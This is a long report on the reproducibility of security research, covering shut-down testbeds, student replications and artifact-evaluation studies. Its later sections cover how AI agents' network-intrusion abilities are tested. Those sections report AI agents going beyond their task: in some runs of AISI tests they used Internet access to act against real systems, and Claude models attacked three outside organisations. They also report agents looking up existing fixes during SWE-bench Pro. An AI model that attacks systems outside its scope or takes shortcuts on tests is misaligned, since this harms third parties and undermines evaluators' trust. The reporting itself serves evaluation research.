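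Emulab gained 160 PCs in June 2005 and another 160 in early 2010. Hermenier and Ricci found that requests for the older types fell almost to zero. Requests for "any" PC also declined, presumably because users didn't want to get machines over ten years old.

This suggests that very few people were repeating old experiments on the original hardware. Researchers could have been repeating them on newer PCs or without specifying a type, but anyone who thought the exact hardware mattered would have had to ask for it. The data also end six years before security conferences began to check the software behind their papers, so demand may have grown since then.

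### What DETERLab's closure left behind

The published accounts of the move from DETERLab to SPHERE don't list which stored experiments went with the users or which stopped working, so we have to infer the likely losses from what an experiment on DETERLab needed.

Scripts and data are the easiest to save, since researchers can copy them anywhere. A network description is harder to reuse because it needs a testbed that supports Emulab's language. Emulab still runs, so some descriptions might work there with changes. An old disk image may not start on a new machine if its operating system lacks drivers for the machine's disk or network card. A procedure written for MAGI, DETERLab's tool for automating experiments, also needs a working copy of MAGI.

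Researchers can no longer use DETERLab to check results that relied on its hardware. The denial-of-service results, for example, depended on DETER's routers. Another team could try the same attack on SPHERE, but if the result differed, they couldn't return to the original routers to find out why.

SPHERE's *Outreach* page lists eight papers and posters and two theses by the testbed's users. Judging by the titles, none is about repeating an old DETERLab experiment. This is only weak evidence that researchers have stopped using the old work, because the list is short and they may have rerun old experiments without publishing anything.

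### Students who rebuilt published experiments

The clearest case of a dismantled testbed hindering reproduction comes from the Stanford University graduate course whose 2012 class tested Mininet-HiFi. *Learning Networking by Reproducing Research Results* (Yan and McKeown, 2017) described the course's first five years, in which 200 students worked on results from 40 papers. By 2020, the course had taught more than 500 students, using over 50 papers, according to P-RECS's *3rd International Workshop on Practical Reproducible Evaluation of Systems* (2020).

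The students worked in pairs and had three weeks for the project:

1. They chose a figure or table that was central to a paper's argument.
2. They contacted the paper's authors, with help from the instructors.
3. They rebuilt the experiment, usually in Mininet or in Mahimahi, an emulator suited to experiments on a single link. The course paid for rented Amazon servers.
4. They published their code, data and findings on a public blog, whether or not they had succeeded.
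5. Another pair installed the code and ran it to check the result.

Yan and McKeown counted a project as successful if the students recreated the experiment and got comparable results. They looked for curves of a similar shape and a good explanation of any differences, rather than identical numbers. A large majority of the projects met this standard. Most of these successes were replications under ACM's current definitions, because the students had built much of the setup themselves.

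The rate is encouraging, but the students chose the papers, met a teaching assistant every week and could ask the original authors for help. Another pair did the final check within days, so it couldn't show whether the new code would still run a few years later.

Students often had to fill gaps in the papers. For 14 of the 40 papers, they had to create their own workload (the traffic or tasks the system handles). Another 17 papers described the workload in enough detail to rebuild it, and only nine had open-source code for it. Sometimes the published code for the system gave different results from the paper, so students had to write the system from scratch.

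Some projects failed because the students were too ambitious. One pair wanted to test a method of adjusting video quality and found the original video and network recordings, but ran out of time looking for a program to solve the method's equations. Others chose an emulator that lacked a feature they needed. Scale was a common limitation even in successful projects. One pair reproduced an attack in which a receiver acknowledges data before it arrives, which makes servers send too fast. Their results looked very similar to those of the original simulation, but they couldn't go beyond 64 victims, even on Amazon's most powerful server.

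In another project, the students tested random early detection, in which a router starts dropping packets before its queue is full. The original paper had found that this gave much higher throughput than an ordinary queue when queues were short, but the students found that the two usually performed equally well. The most likely explanation was that TCP had improved since the original experiment, so both results could be correct for their time.

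The dismantled testbed came up in a project on Hedera, which spreads large transfers over several paths. The original paper compared Hedera with ECMP, a simpler, standard way to divide traffic between paths. The students ran both methods on real hardware and in Mininet. Their Hedera results matched the paper's, but ECMP performed much better than the paper had reported.

The students then turned on spanning tree, a protocol that prevents loops by disabling spare links, and ECMP's performance dropped to exactly the level in the paper. The original researchers may therefore have left the protocol on by accident, since it makes little sense in a test of a method that needs several paths and nobody would expect to find it in a data centre. This would have made Hedera's advantage look larger than it was. The students asked the researchers to check, but the researchers had taken the testbed apart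 years earlier.

The students found a plausible cause of the failure only because they had rebuilt the experiment in two ways and changed one setting at a time. If they had just rerun the original setup with spanning tree still on, they would have got the published result and might have considered it confirmed.

### How conferences check artifacts

Most researchers can't spend three weeks, with a teaching assistant's help, on every paper they want to build on. Conferences have tried to make rerunning experiments easier through artifact evaluation, in which a committee of other researchers tests the software and data behind accepted papers. ACSAC and WiSec, two applied security conferences, introduced it in 2017. USENIX Security, one of the field's four leading conferences, followed in 2020.

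The committees award badges, and authors can apply for more than one.

| Badge | What the evaluators look for |
|---|---|
| Available | Anyone can download the artifact from permanent public storage |
| Functional | The artifact has instructions, includes the key components and runs |
| Reproduced | The evaluators obtained the paper's main results with the artifact |

The requirements vary between conferences and have become stricter. At the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), another of the four leading conferences, authors can no longer earn the first badge with just a link to their own website. According to IEEE S&P's *Badges*, they must put a final copy in a public archive that gives it a permanent identifier. The criteria for the second badge include enough documentation for readers to use the artifact themselves, according to secartifacts, a website about artifact evaluation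 at security conferences.

The evaluators also get help that later users don't. IEEE S&P's *Artifact Evaluation Process* requires at least one author to be reachable and to answer questions promptly throughout the evaluation. This is a sensible way to fix small problems, but unless the authors add their answers to the instructions, an artifact can pass the evaluation and still leave later users stuck.

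Artifact evaluation has become common. ReproDB's *Systems vs. Security* counts 2,170 evaluated artifacts from eight security conferences and workshops between 2017 and 2026, and 861 from seven conferences on computer systems. Some conferences now require authors to share their artifacts. Under USENIX Security's *Ethics and open science policy*, the conference rejects papers whose authors don't comply, even ones it has already accepted. ReproDB reports that such rules more than doubled participation in evaluation in one year.

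It is unclear whether recent policy changes have made researchers share more. In *Not All Those Who Share Are Lost*, Vansteenhuyse, Bols and colleagues (2026) used a program they wrote, ArtiFinder, to look for links to artifacts in nearly 9,000 papers from the four leading security conferences since 2000. Sharing had risen steadily, but the policy changes didn't consistently coincide with further increases.

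The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because Vansteenhuyse and colleagues counted artifacts that authors had shared, while ReproDB counts those that went through evaluation. Authors who would have posted their code anyway may now also submit it for evaluation.

Vansteenhuyse and colleagues did find that the new policies coincided with a clear move to more stable hosting services. *Research artifacts and citations in computer systems papers* reports that about 20% of shared artifacts were no longer accessible four years after publication, mostly because they had been hosted on personal or university websites.

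### Running the code from thousands of papers

Code can fail even when the link to it works. In *Get in Researchers; We’re Measuring Reproducibility* (2023), Olszewski, Lu and colleagues tested this with 744 papers that used machine learning, published at the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. They chose machine learning partly because it needs less special equipment than fields such as wireless security.

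They found code for 298 of the papers, or 40%. They followed the instructions for each artifact and spent up to an hour setting it up and fixing errors. If they had to train a model, they let it train for up to ten hours. They counted a result as reproduced if it came within 5% of the published figure.

Only 44% of the artifacts ran, and 20% gave the same results as the paper. Those 20% were about 59 artifacts, or 8% of the original 744 papers. The ten-hour limit probably made some results look worse than they were, since some models needed months of training. But many artifacts had more basic problems. One had more than 70 files and no instructions, and its main program was commented out, so it did nothing. Another was meant to support a claim of better performance, but it only printed "DONE!".

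Olszewski and colleagues also compared the share of papers with code before and after 2020, when USENIX Security introduced artifact evaluation. The difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.068), and they concluded that the committees had not yet achieved their goals. That conclusion is too harsh, because the data covered only three years after the change and the other three conferences had no evaluation committee in any of those years. Even a considerable effect at USENIX Security could have been hard to detect.

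*Reproducibility in Applied Security Conferences* (Olszewski, Lu and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study with a better comparison. It covered all 2,009 full papers from four conferences between 2013 and 2023. ACSAC and WiSec had introduced artifact evaluation in 2017, while AsiaCCS and EuroS&P had none. The researchers again spent up to an hour on each artifact, with up to ten hours for training models or installing large packages.

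They found artifacts for 579 papers, or 29%. Of the artifacts they tested, 35% ran, 51% still didn't run after an hour, and 11% needed equipment or licences that the researchers didn't have. The remaining 3% hadn't finished after ten hours. Only 78 papers, or 3.9% of the total, had an artifact that ran and was also designed to reproduce the paper's results. The other 96% aren't necessarily wrong, because most had no shared artifact to test, and others had a useful tool but not the scripts for their experiments.

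Of papers published in 2013, about 3% had an artifact and under 1% had one that still ran. For 2023, these figures were 50% and 21%. However, the older artifacts had had ten more years in which to break, so testing old and new code at the same time doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from artifacts being better made and how much from their being newer.

Artifact evaluation seemed to help at ACSAC but not at WiSec. ACSAC's evaluated artifacts were more likely to run than its unevaluated ones, by somewhere between 7 and 54 percentage points. At WiSec, the difference was somewhere between 18 points worse and 27 points better, so the data are compatible with either a benefit or no effect. ACSAC gave authors about a month to fix problems as evaluators found them. At WiSec, authors submitted a virtual machine, and the evaluators tested it and reported the result.

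ACSAC's approach may well be better, but authors at both conferences chose whether to submit their artifacts for evaluation. Those who had already written good code were probably more willing to have it checked, which would make evaluated artifacts look better even if the committee's review had not improved them.

The researchers also looked at how artifacts with each badge performed.

| Badge | Artifacts with the badge | Share that ran |
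|---|---|---|
| Available | 20 | 20% |
| Functional | 140 | 52% |
| Reproduced | 22 | 67% |

The order makes sense, although there were few artifacts with the first and last badges. When artifacts with the "reproduced" badge failed, it was mainly because they needed data that the authors hadn't released, or equipment such as Apple AirTags or special radios. Some badges were hard to justify. One artifact had all three, but the files online produced only some supplementary figures. Other badges were lower than the artifact deserved. One paper had only the "functional" badge, probably because its authors hadn't applied for the higher one, but the researchers reproduced every claim in it.

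### What happened to 97 artifacts that had worked

An artifact that fails today may never have worked. To avoid this problem, Mirkovic, Liang and Balenson (2026), in *Measuring Ease of Reuse for Security Research Artifacts with Results-Reproduced Badges*, tested only artifacts with the highest badge. Independent evaluators had already run all of them and obtained the papers' key results. The 97 artifacts came from ACSAC and PETS, a privacy conference, in 2020 and one more recent year.

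*Even Verified Cybersecurity Research Artifacts Can Be Hard to Reuse* (Ballon, 2026) describes how the team approached each paper like a researcher who wanted to build on it. They looked for the artifact, checked that it was complete, recreated its computing environment and tried to run it with the published instructions. They could search the web and ask AI tools for help with errors, but they didn't contact the original authors. They generally stopped after an hour.

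| Stage | Artifacts lost | Artifacts left |
|---|---|---|
| All artifacts with the highest badge | – | 97 |
| Missing, or without essential components | 12 | 85 |
| Needed hardware or software that isn't widely available | 23 | 62 |
| Didn't run within an hour | 19 | 43 |

The team could reuse 43 of the 97 artifacts (44%). Only 23 of those were easy to reuse, meaning they took less than ten minutes of active work.

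The 44% success rate depends heavily on a researcher's time and equipment. With only ten minutes per artifact, it would have been 24%. It would rise to 64% if all 19 artifacts that ran out of time would have worked after a few days, and could reach 88% if the researcher also had all the special hardware and software. The other 12 artifacts were missing or incomplete, so more effort spent running the code would not help.

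The one-hour limit is reasonable for someone comparing a new method with ten older ones, but too short for someone whose whole project depends on a particular artifact. The result could change as AI tools improve, since many of the problems involved software versions and incomplete instructions.

The team didn't check whether the artifacts still gave the published results. They also counted an artifact as reused once they had installed and run it, but most researchers would need to do more than that. Mirkovic told Ballon that changing someone's code or using it with different data can be much harder than running it. The 44% figure may be too high in this respect.

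Three artifacts that had worked during evaluation were unusable four months later. Changes in other people's software can cause this. In the 2025 study by Olszewski and colleagues, some artifacts needed package versions that no longer existed, and one relied on another developer's code that had since changed.

The artifacts also came in many formats, including virtual machines, Docker containers and packages for several programming languages. About 38% used more than one format. Each format can work well, but a researcher who wants to compare five systems may have to learn five ways to install them.

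Mirkovic and Balenson help to run SPHERE and propose shared infrastructure as part of the solution, so they have an interest in showing that the present arrangements work badly. Their method was fairly generous to the artifacts, though, and a different team, Olszewski and colleagues, reached a similar conclusion in a 2025 study, in which 67% of the artifacts with the highest badge ran. Much of the gap between the two studies' results comes from special requirements, which ruled out 10% of artifacts in Olszewski and colleagues' study and 24% in Mirkovic and Balenson's.

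### Making artifacts easier to find and run

Researchers have proposed several remedies, which would help at different stages. One is SEARCCH, an online catalogue meant to help people find and share cybersecurity artifacts. People from the groups behind Emulab and DETERLab helped develop it. Balenson, Tinnel and colleagues wrote in *Toward Findable, Accessible, Interoperable, and Reusable Cybersecurity Artifacts* (2022) that the field had no established standards for sharing, which left many artifacts incomplete or hard to find.

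SEARCCH doesn't seem to have solved the problem. Four years later, *ReproDB* still identified a need to search security and systems artifacts by topic. It describes a search engine that automatically collects evaluation results from 13 conferences. This has a practical advantage over a catalogue that relies on researchers to add their own work, but it covers only artifacts that have been evaluated.

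Better searching can help only with the first stage. Even if a catalogue had helped Mirkovic and colleagues find complete copies of all 12 missing or incomplete artifacts, 42 others would still have needed special resources or failed to run within an hour.

A standard environment could help with many of those problems. When authors test an artifact only on their own computers, they can easily forget a package they installed years ago. A fresh testbed machine doesn't have that package, so the omission shows up immediately. Later users can start from the same kind of machine instead of guessing what the authors had. A testbed can also provide some equipment that individual researchers lack.

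Running artifacts on a testbed is also safer. One artifact in the 2025 study turned off a protection that makes attacks on a computer's memory harder and never turned it back on, and the instructions didn't mention the change. This would be a serious security problem on a researcher's own computer, but on a testbed, loading the next disk image would undo it.

IEEE S&P adopted this approach on a large scale for its 2026 conference, requiring authors to test their code on public research infrastructure whenever possible. According to IEEE S&P's *Evaluation*, evaluators used SPHERE for more than half of the artifacts, and CloudLab and Chameleon for a few. The organisers also put information about each artifact into a standard machine-readable format.

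They believe this helped make the artifacts easy to reuse. That is plausible, but the evaluation shows only that the artifacts worked at the time. A much better test would be for someone without access to the authors to try them again in a few years, as Mirkovic and colleagues did with older artifacts.

The University of Florida team behind the two Olszewski studies is trying to do something similar for older work. They put every available artifact from the 2025 study in a container and are moving all 579 to SPHERE. This should prevent some of them from disappearing and will save other researchers from repeating the setup, but it won't make the broken ones work.

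### Keeping an artifact up to date

A standard environment also becomes outdated eventually. Mirkovic and Balenson (2026) argue in *Living Artifacts* that artifact evaluation has improved the availability and quality of artifacts but hasn't yet led to more reuse. They want researchers to treat artifacts more like open-source software, which other people can repair and extend after its release.

Under their proposal, the published version would stay unchanged. Other researchers could create new versions that work with current software or add new features. Each new version would link to the original, run on public research infrastructure and credit the people who worked on it.

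This could have saved the three artifacts that stopped working within four months, if somebody had been willing to repair them. Open-source projects survive when enough people use them, but most research code has few users. The credit system is meant to encourage contributions, though a researcher may still get more recognition for a new paper than for fixing an old program. Popular artifacts would probably be maintained, while the rest would stop working much as they do now.

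Updating an artifact can also change its results. Suppose someone had updated the random early detection experiment for each new version of Linux. The code would still run, but the method's advantage would have gradually shrunk as TCP improved. A new user might think the original results were wrong.

Keeping the published version helps only if it still runs. A maintainer could avoid much of the confusion by running the old and new versions side by side while both still work and recording any differences. For example, if throughput rises from 80 to 95 Mbps after an operating system update, later users will know the update caused the change.

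### The risk of relying on one testbed

If most security artifacts depend on SPHERE, they could all stop working when it closes. Earlier testbeds have closed, DETERLab after 20 years and PlanetLab's American operation after about 18. SPHERE's construction funding covers only four years, so it will need other funding to keep running after that.

But artifacts that don't depend on a shared testbed also disappear, though less noticeably. The Hedera researchers had their own testbed, and it was gone when the students needed it. Judging by the figures on broken links and expired software, many artifacts fail within a few years, long before a typical testbed closes. For the first decade or so, a researcher's code is probably safer on a maintained public testbed than on a university web page.

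A closure is also easier to prepare for than thousands of separate failures. The operators know which experiments they have, so they can tell users to copy their files, or they can build tools to convert old experiment descriptions. But without a public record of what happened to DETERLab's stored experiments, nobody can say how well its orderly closure protected the research.

The danger is much greater if the testbed holds the only copy. IEEE S&P guards against this by requiring the files for an artifact with the "available" badge to also be stored permanently in a public archive that doesn't depend on SPHERE. If SPHERE closed, researchers would still have the code and data but would need to recreate the environment. This would be easier if the authors had also archived the disk image, instructions for building it and a description of the network that doesn't rely on SPHERE's own software.

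Evaluators could find hidden dependencies by running a sample of artifacts on a second testbed. If an artifact works on SPHERE but fails on CloudLab, the authors can fix the problem while they still remember how the code works. A second run would also help reveal emulation errors.

Most programs that need only a few ordinary servers should be fairly easy to move to another testbed, but that testbed is unlikely to have the same household devices and industrial models as SPHERE. Researchers who use that equipment should archive detailed measurements as well as code, because the measurements may be the only part that anyone can still check if SPHERE closes.

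## How current tests of AI agents build and report their networks

Outsiders can rarely rerun a test of an AI agent's intrusion abilities, because the best-known AI test networks are private and testers sometimes use a model version that nobody else can access. Readers therefore depend on what testers publish about how they built the network and what happened in each run.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

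The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a small company network called The Last Ones. According to The Decoder, it has around 20 hosts in four subnets (separate sections of the network). The agent starts without passwords and has to reach a protected database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it.

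AISI reports how often an agent finishes and how many steps it completes on average. The average number of steps is useful when most runs fail, because it distinguishes an agent that stops at step 5 from one that stops at step 30.

The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported the first complete solution in April 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from Anthropic, finished in 3 of 10 runs and completed an average of 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

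AISI's second network, Cooling Tower, focuses on operational technology, the systems that control physical equipment. Mythos Preview couldn't complete it. The model got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result shows little about how well it could attack industrial equipment.

The AI Security Institute later tested a newer version of the same model and published the results in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

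| Model | Solved The Last Ones | Solved Cooling Tower |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, first version | 3 of 10 runs | No |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 runs | 3 of 10 runs |
| GPT-5.5, first report | 2 of 10 runs | – |
| GPT-5.5, later report | 3 of 10 runs | – |

Both versions of Mythos Preview had the same name, so a score reported under that name alone could refer to either. AISI did tell readers that the version had changed.

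Ten runs can't measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate goes from about 7% to 65%. The improvement from 3 to 6 successes is also uncertain. If the two versions were equally capable and nine of the 20 runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The solutions to Cooling Tower are further evidence of improvement, although AISI didn't report the number of earlier attempts.

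The change in GPT-5.5's score is harder to interpret. AISI may have repeated the test or rescored one of the original runs, but it doesn't explain the change in the later post. One extra success hardly affects the estimate of the model's ability, but readers comparing the two posts can't tell whether they describe the same ten runs.

AISI also limits the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model reads and writes. Agents could use up to 100 million tokens per run on The Last Ones, and the best agents were still improving at that limit, so a failure means the agent didn't finish within its budget.

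AISI had fewer than ten full-length runs for three older models. It averaged 15 runs up to 10 million tokens, but only five from there to 100 million. The average could jump at 10 million tokens simply because ten runs drop out. AISI marked this point on its graph, so readers can allow for it.

Neither network had active defenders or defensive tools, and agents weren't penalized for setting off alerts. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended company networks once somebody had gained access to them. This conclusion is reasonable, and AISI didn't extend it to well-defended networks.

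### Zero Energy

The AI Security Institute (AISI) built a harder network, Zero Energy, to address some of these limits. It represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. Its security is stronger, and the designers didn't plant a route for the agent to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) presented the results on 1 December.

An agent's success is more impressive when no route was planted, but the network is harder to check. In The Last Ones, testers could follow the intended route themselves to confirm it still worked. Zero Energy had no planted route, so until an agent first succeeded, a failure could have meant that no route existed.

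Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months on the network and built it with the security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design.

Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds details from AISI's technical report. The network has separate groups of Windows accounts and computers for the company's offices, management systems and research. Its defences include a special workstation for administrators, protection for internal traffic and security software on the computers. The agent starts on a virtual machine that can reach the network but has no account there. To succeed, the agent must gain administrator control of the research systems.

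AISI tested three models from OpenAI with their usual safeguards against hacking turned off.

| Model | Solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), an unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early. AISI disclosed the lost run and didn't count it as a failure. It also acknowledged that GPT-5.6 Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions.

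The results for the two newer models are much stronger evidence than 3 successes in 10. But a model that solved the network only 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times in a row. News reports emphasised GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50 and took 5 hours 18 minutes, roughly a third of the median time.

Some of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs must have overlapped. Constantin reports that AISI tested the model from 10 to 13 November, a period of at most 96 hours. Half of the 12 runs took at least 15.4 hours each and the others at least 5.3, for a total of at least about 124 hours. Overlapping runs are harmless if each agent has its own copy of the network and enough computing power, but copies that share physical machines can slow each other down, as Emulab's virtual hosts did.

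### Two ways the test setup changed Zero Energy

A setup mistake in Zero Energy's router gave the agents more access to internal systems than AISI had intended. They still had no passwords, but they started in almost the same position as an attacker who had already broken into part of the network. The results are therefore good evidence that the two Astra models could take over the network from inside, but much weaker evidence that they could have broken in from outside.

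This is an emulation error, and repeating the test can't reveal it because all 23 successful runs could have had the same head start. The comparison between models is probably more reliable, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed even with the extra access. However, a more capable model may have been better at noticing and using the mistake, so the error may not have helped all models equally. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

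AISI made the other change deliberately, turning off a Windows protection that keeps important passwords and keys in a small virtual machine, separate from the rest of the system. Zero Energy's computers were themselves virtual machines, and the protection didn't work well inside them. Turning it off made the network less secure than the same design would have been on physical computers. Nobody has measured how much this helped the agents.

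Other simplifications came from the design. Zorz lists several that AISI acknowledged:

- Security software could react automatically, but no person or AI system investigated alerts.
- The network was small and had no cloud services, real users or clutter from old systems.
- The computers had only the security updates available before September 2026.

Some of these differences probably made the attack easier, but others could have made it harder, because a larger network with cloud services and careless users offers more ways in. Zero Energy therefore shouldn't be treated as simply an easier version of a real company's network.

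AISI's openness about these faults matters because people use the results for more than comparing models. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI had rated both GPT-6.2 models "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level in its safety policy, and that AISI thought its own results supported this rating.

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has built other networks since April. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) presented results from three new ones with stronger security. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model that anyone can download, did about as well as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June. Neither model could complete AISI's hardest network.

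### MHBench and other tests

MHBench is a collection of test networks, so it depends less on the quirks of a single design. *Incalmo* (2025) presents 40 of these networks, each with 22 to 50 hosts. A program generated the layouts of 30 of them, using structures similar to those of real organisations. The networks also vary in their security weaknesses and in how complicated the attack is.

Anyone comparing MHBench scores needs to know which version the testers used. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a survey of automated security testing, describes the earlier version as ten networks with 25 to 50 hosts each. The same agent may have a different average score over ten networks than over 40.

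Incalmo is a program that sits between a language model and the network. The model chooses general tasks, such as moving to another computer, and Incalmo's code carries out the details, until the model declares that it has finished or time runs out. The score therefore measures the model and Incalmo together, and the same model could score better or worse with a different program.

On MHBench, an agent succeeds by obtaining important data or gaining access to a key computer. According to the survey, networks like these are expensive to build and maintain, and are still too small and simple to show how an agent would perform in a large company.

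*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) presents a study that added AI defenders to MHBench. The researchers first tested two models as attackers in eight undefended networks, scoring them by the number of targets captured. Then they chose two networks and tried two types of defence:

1. A single AI defender protected one important host. In the larger network, the researchers tried three positions: a web server, a management database and an employee's computer.
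2. Every host had its own defender. This took six defenders in the smaller network and 30 in the larger one.

The researchers chose these two networks because attackers had completed the whole attack on them without a defender present. This makes sense, since a defender can't improve the outcome if the attack already fails. But if the original attack succeeded partly by luck, the attacker would probably do worse the second time even without a defender. The undefended test therefore needs enough runs to rule this out.

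Each session also lasted only 60 minutes, while the fastest solution to Zero Energy took more than five hours. A defence that holds for an hour may not stop an agent that has much longer to try.

Private companies run similar tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports results from CyScenarioBench, which tests whether a model can plan and complete a whole attack and recover from setbacks. The average success rate rose from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 59% for GPT-6 Astra. On a separate set of smaller challenges, GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of 22 at least once. Counting challenges solved at least once can make an unreliable agent look dependable, because an agent that solves a challenge 30% of the time has a 97% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts.

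Developers also include outside tests in their system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Section 3*, an online digest of the card for Mythos Preview, describes tests on small company networks with no active defences, little monitoring and slow responses to attacks. These conditions are much like those in The Last Ones, so both sets of results support the same narrow conclusion about weakly defended networks.

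### What the testers disclose

The columns in this table are based on problems that arose on earlier testbeds. For The Last Ones and Cooling Tower, "not stated" means not stated in AISI's two posts on results. AISI describes the networks in more detail in a separate paper. A dash leaves the question open and doesn't mean "no".

| Network | Is the description public? | Is it rebuilt or reset before each run? | Is it checked before and during a run? | Are defenders and ordinary users present? | Is there outside access? | Are failed runs reported? |
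|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Yes, in a paper | Not stated | Not stated | No defenders; users not stated | Not stated | Yes, with average steps and the range across runs |
| Cooling Tower | Yes, in a paper | Not stated | Not stated | No defenders; users not stated | Not stated | Partly; number of early attempts not stated |
| Zero Energy | Yes, in a technical report | – | – | Automatic protection only; no real users | No Internet access | Yes, including one interrupted run |
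| MHBench | Yes, in a paper | – | – | AI defenders in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* | – | – |

A public description of a network isn't necessarily enough to rebuild it. A reader can learn from a paper that the network has 20 hosts in four subnets, but also needs the disk images, accounts and settings to copy it.

AISI reports failures fairly well. Its results show that Mythos Preview failed seven of its first ten runs on The Last Ones, and how far it got on average. This is much better than publishing only the successful runs.

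The posts give less detail about the state of the network at the start of a run. An attacking agent can change passwords, leave tools behind or crash a service, which may make the attack much easier or impossible for the next agent on the same network. AISI probably gives each agent a fresh network, because a result like "3 of 10" would mean little otherwise. But readers don't know what a fresh network includes, or whether anyone checks that it matches the previous one.

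Failures are also hard to interpret without checks during the run. Suppose the only route to the database goes through a web server, and the server crashes in the third hour for reasons unrelated to the agent. The agent will fail, and its score will look like evidence of limited ability. AISI's treatment of the interrupted Zero Energy run shows that it separates at least some infrastructure faults from agent failures. But one stopped service among dozens may be harder to notice than a complete breakdown.

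### When agents reached the real Internet

Outside access became a serious problem in 2026, when agents in a small number of runs of an AI Security Institute (AISI) cybersecurity test used the Internet to act against real systems. AISI had given them Internet access so that they would have the same tools as a real attacker. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI then paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests, tightened control of Internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered its test design. AISI was ready to resume most of the paused tests by 1 October.

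Anthropic had a similar problem, but there the access was accidental. *Anthropic confirms its AI breached 3 organizations during testing* (Kelley, 2026) reports that three Claude models had this Internet access during security tests and attacked outside systems. Anthropic already had experience with such tests, having run them regularly since February 2025. In its later report on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", partly because the recent incidents had made it less certain.

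AI agents are harder to predict than the worms that DETER kept isolated, because an agent can choose new targets and methods during a run.

The Zero Energy agents had no Internet access, so they could not attack outside systems. This also made the runs easier to compare, since no website could change between runs. But a real attacker could look up documentation or download new tools, which is one reason to accept AISI's description of its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", at least for what the models could do on this network.

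AISI's new live monitoring is meant to catch agents that go beyond their task, so it wouldn't necessarily reveal that a server inside the test network had stopped working.

### How much the environment alone can change a score

The best measurements of how the environment can affect an agent's score come from coding tests, in which an agent writes or repairs software. The agent usually works in one container in these tests, whereas an intrusion test depends on many hosts and the connections between them. The percentages from coding tests therefore should not be used to correct scores from a test network.

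Anthropic noticed that its results on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test in which agents complete tasks by typing commands on a computer, didn't match the public leaderboard. As many as 6% of the tasks were failing because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

The cause was a difference in how the systems enforced memory and processor limits. Each task in the test has a recommended amount of each resource, and both systems followed that recommendation. However, Anthropic's system stopped a container as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the system behind the leaderboard allowed temporary increases.

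Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* describes an experiment that ran the same model, tasks and surrounding software under six resource settings, from strict limits to no limits.

| Resource setting | Infrastructure errors | Change in success rate from strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Strict limits | 5.8% | – |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | No clear change (p = 0.40) |
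| No limits | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the recommended amount, extra resources mainly prevented crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway.

Beyond that point, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 percentage points, but the success rate rose by almost 4. Even if every prevented crash had become a success, this would explain less than half of the increase. The rest came from agents using methods that needed more memory or processing power, so the test had become easier.

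In one task, some models first installed a large set of data-processing tools. This worked under generous memory limits, but under strict ones the container ran out of memory before the agent had written any of its solution. Other models wrote the necessary mathematical code themselves and needed much less memory. Changing the limits could therefore help some models more than others and alter their ranking.

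Anthropic found a smaller effect on SWE-bench, where agents fix problems in existing software. It tested 227 problems with ten attempts at each, and scores were only 1.54 percentage points higher with five times the normal memory. A smaller effect is plausible because these tasks need fewer resources. Anthropic also noticed that scores seemed to vary with the time of day, perhaps because its models responded more slowly when demand was high, but it didn't measure this properly.

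Anthropic recommends that test designers specify both the resources an agent is guaranteed and the point at which the system stops it. It advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 percentage points until testers do this consistently, though that threshold is specific to coding tests.

Agents' scores also vary when the environment doesn't change. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 attempts on a version of SWE-bench, using three models and two kinds of agent software. The score for a single run varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which run they selected. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even with the models' random sampling turned off.

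Outside access can have a much larger effect than memory. Cursor, which makes coding software, found that agents taking a test called SWE-bench Pro were often looking up existing fixes for the problems. Cursor then hid the history of the software being fixed, restricted Internet access, and ran the test again.

| Model | Original score | Restricted score |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 Max | 87.1% | 73.0% |
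| Cursor's Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% |

The gap between the models grew from 12.4 to 19 percentage points, so the restrictions changed the comparison as well as the scores. Cursor also found that 63% of Opus's successful solutions had used an existing fix. Opus's score fell by much less than that, which suggests that it could have solved many of those problems without one. Some of the decline may also have come from losing legitimate help, such as online documentation.

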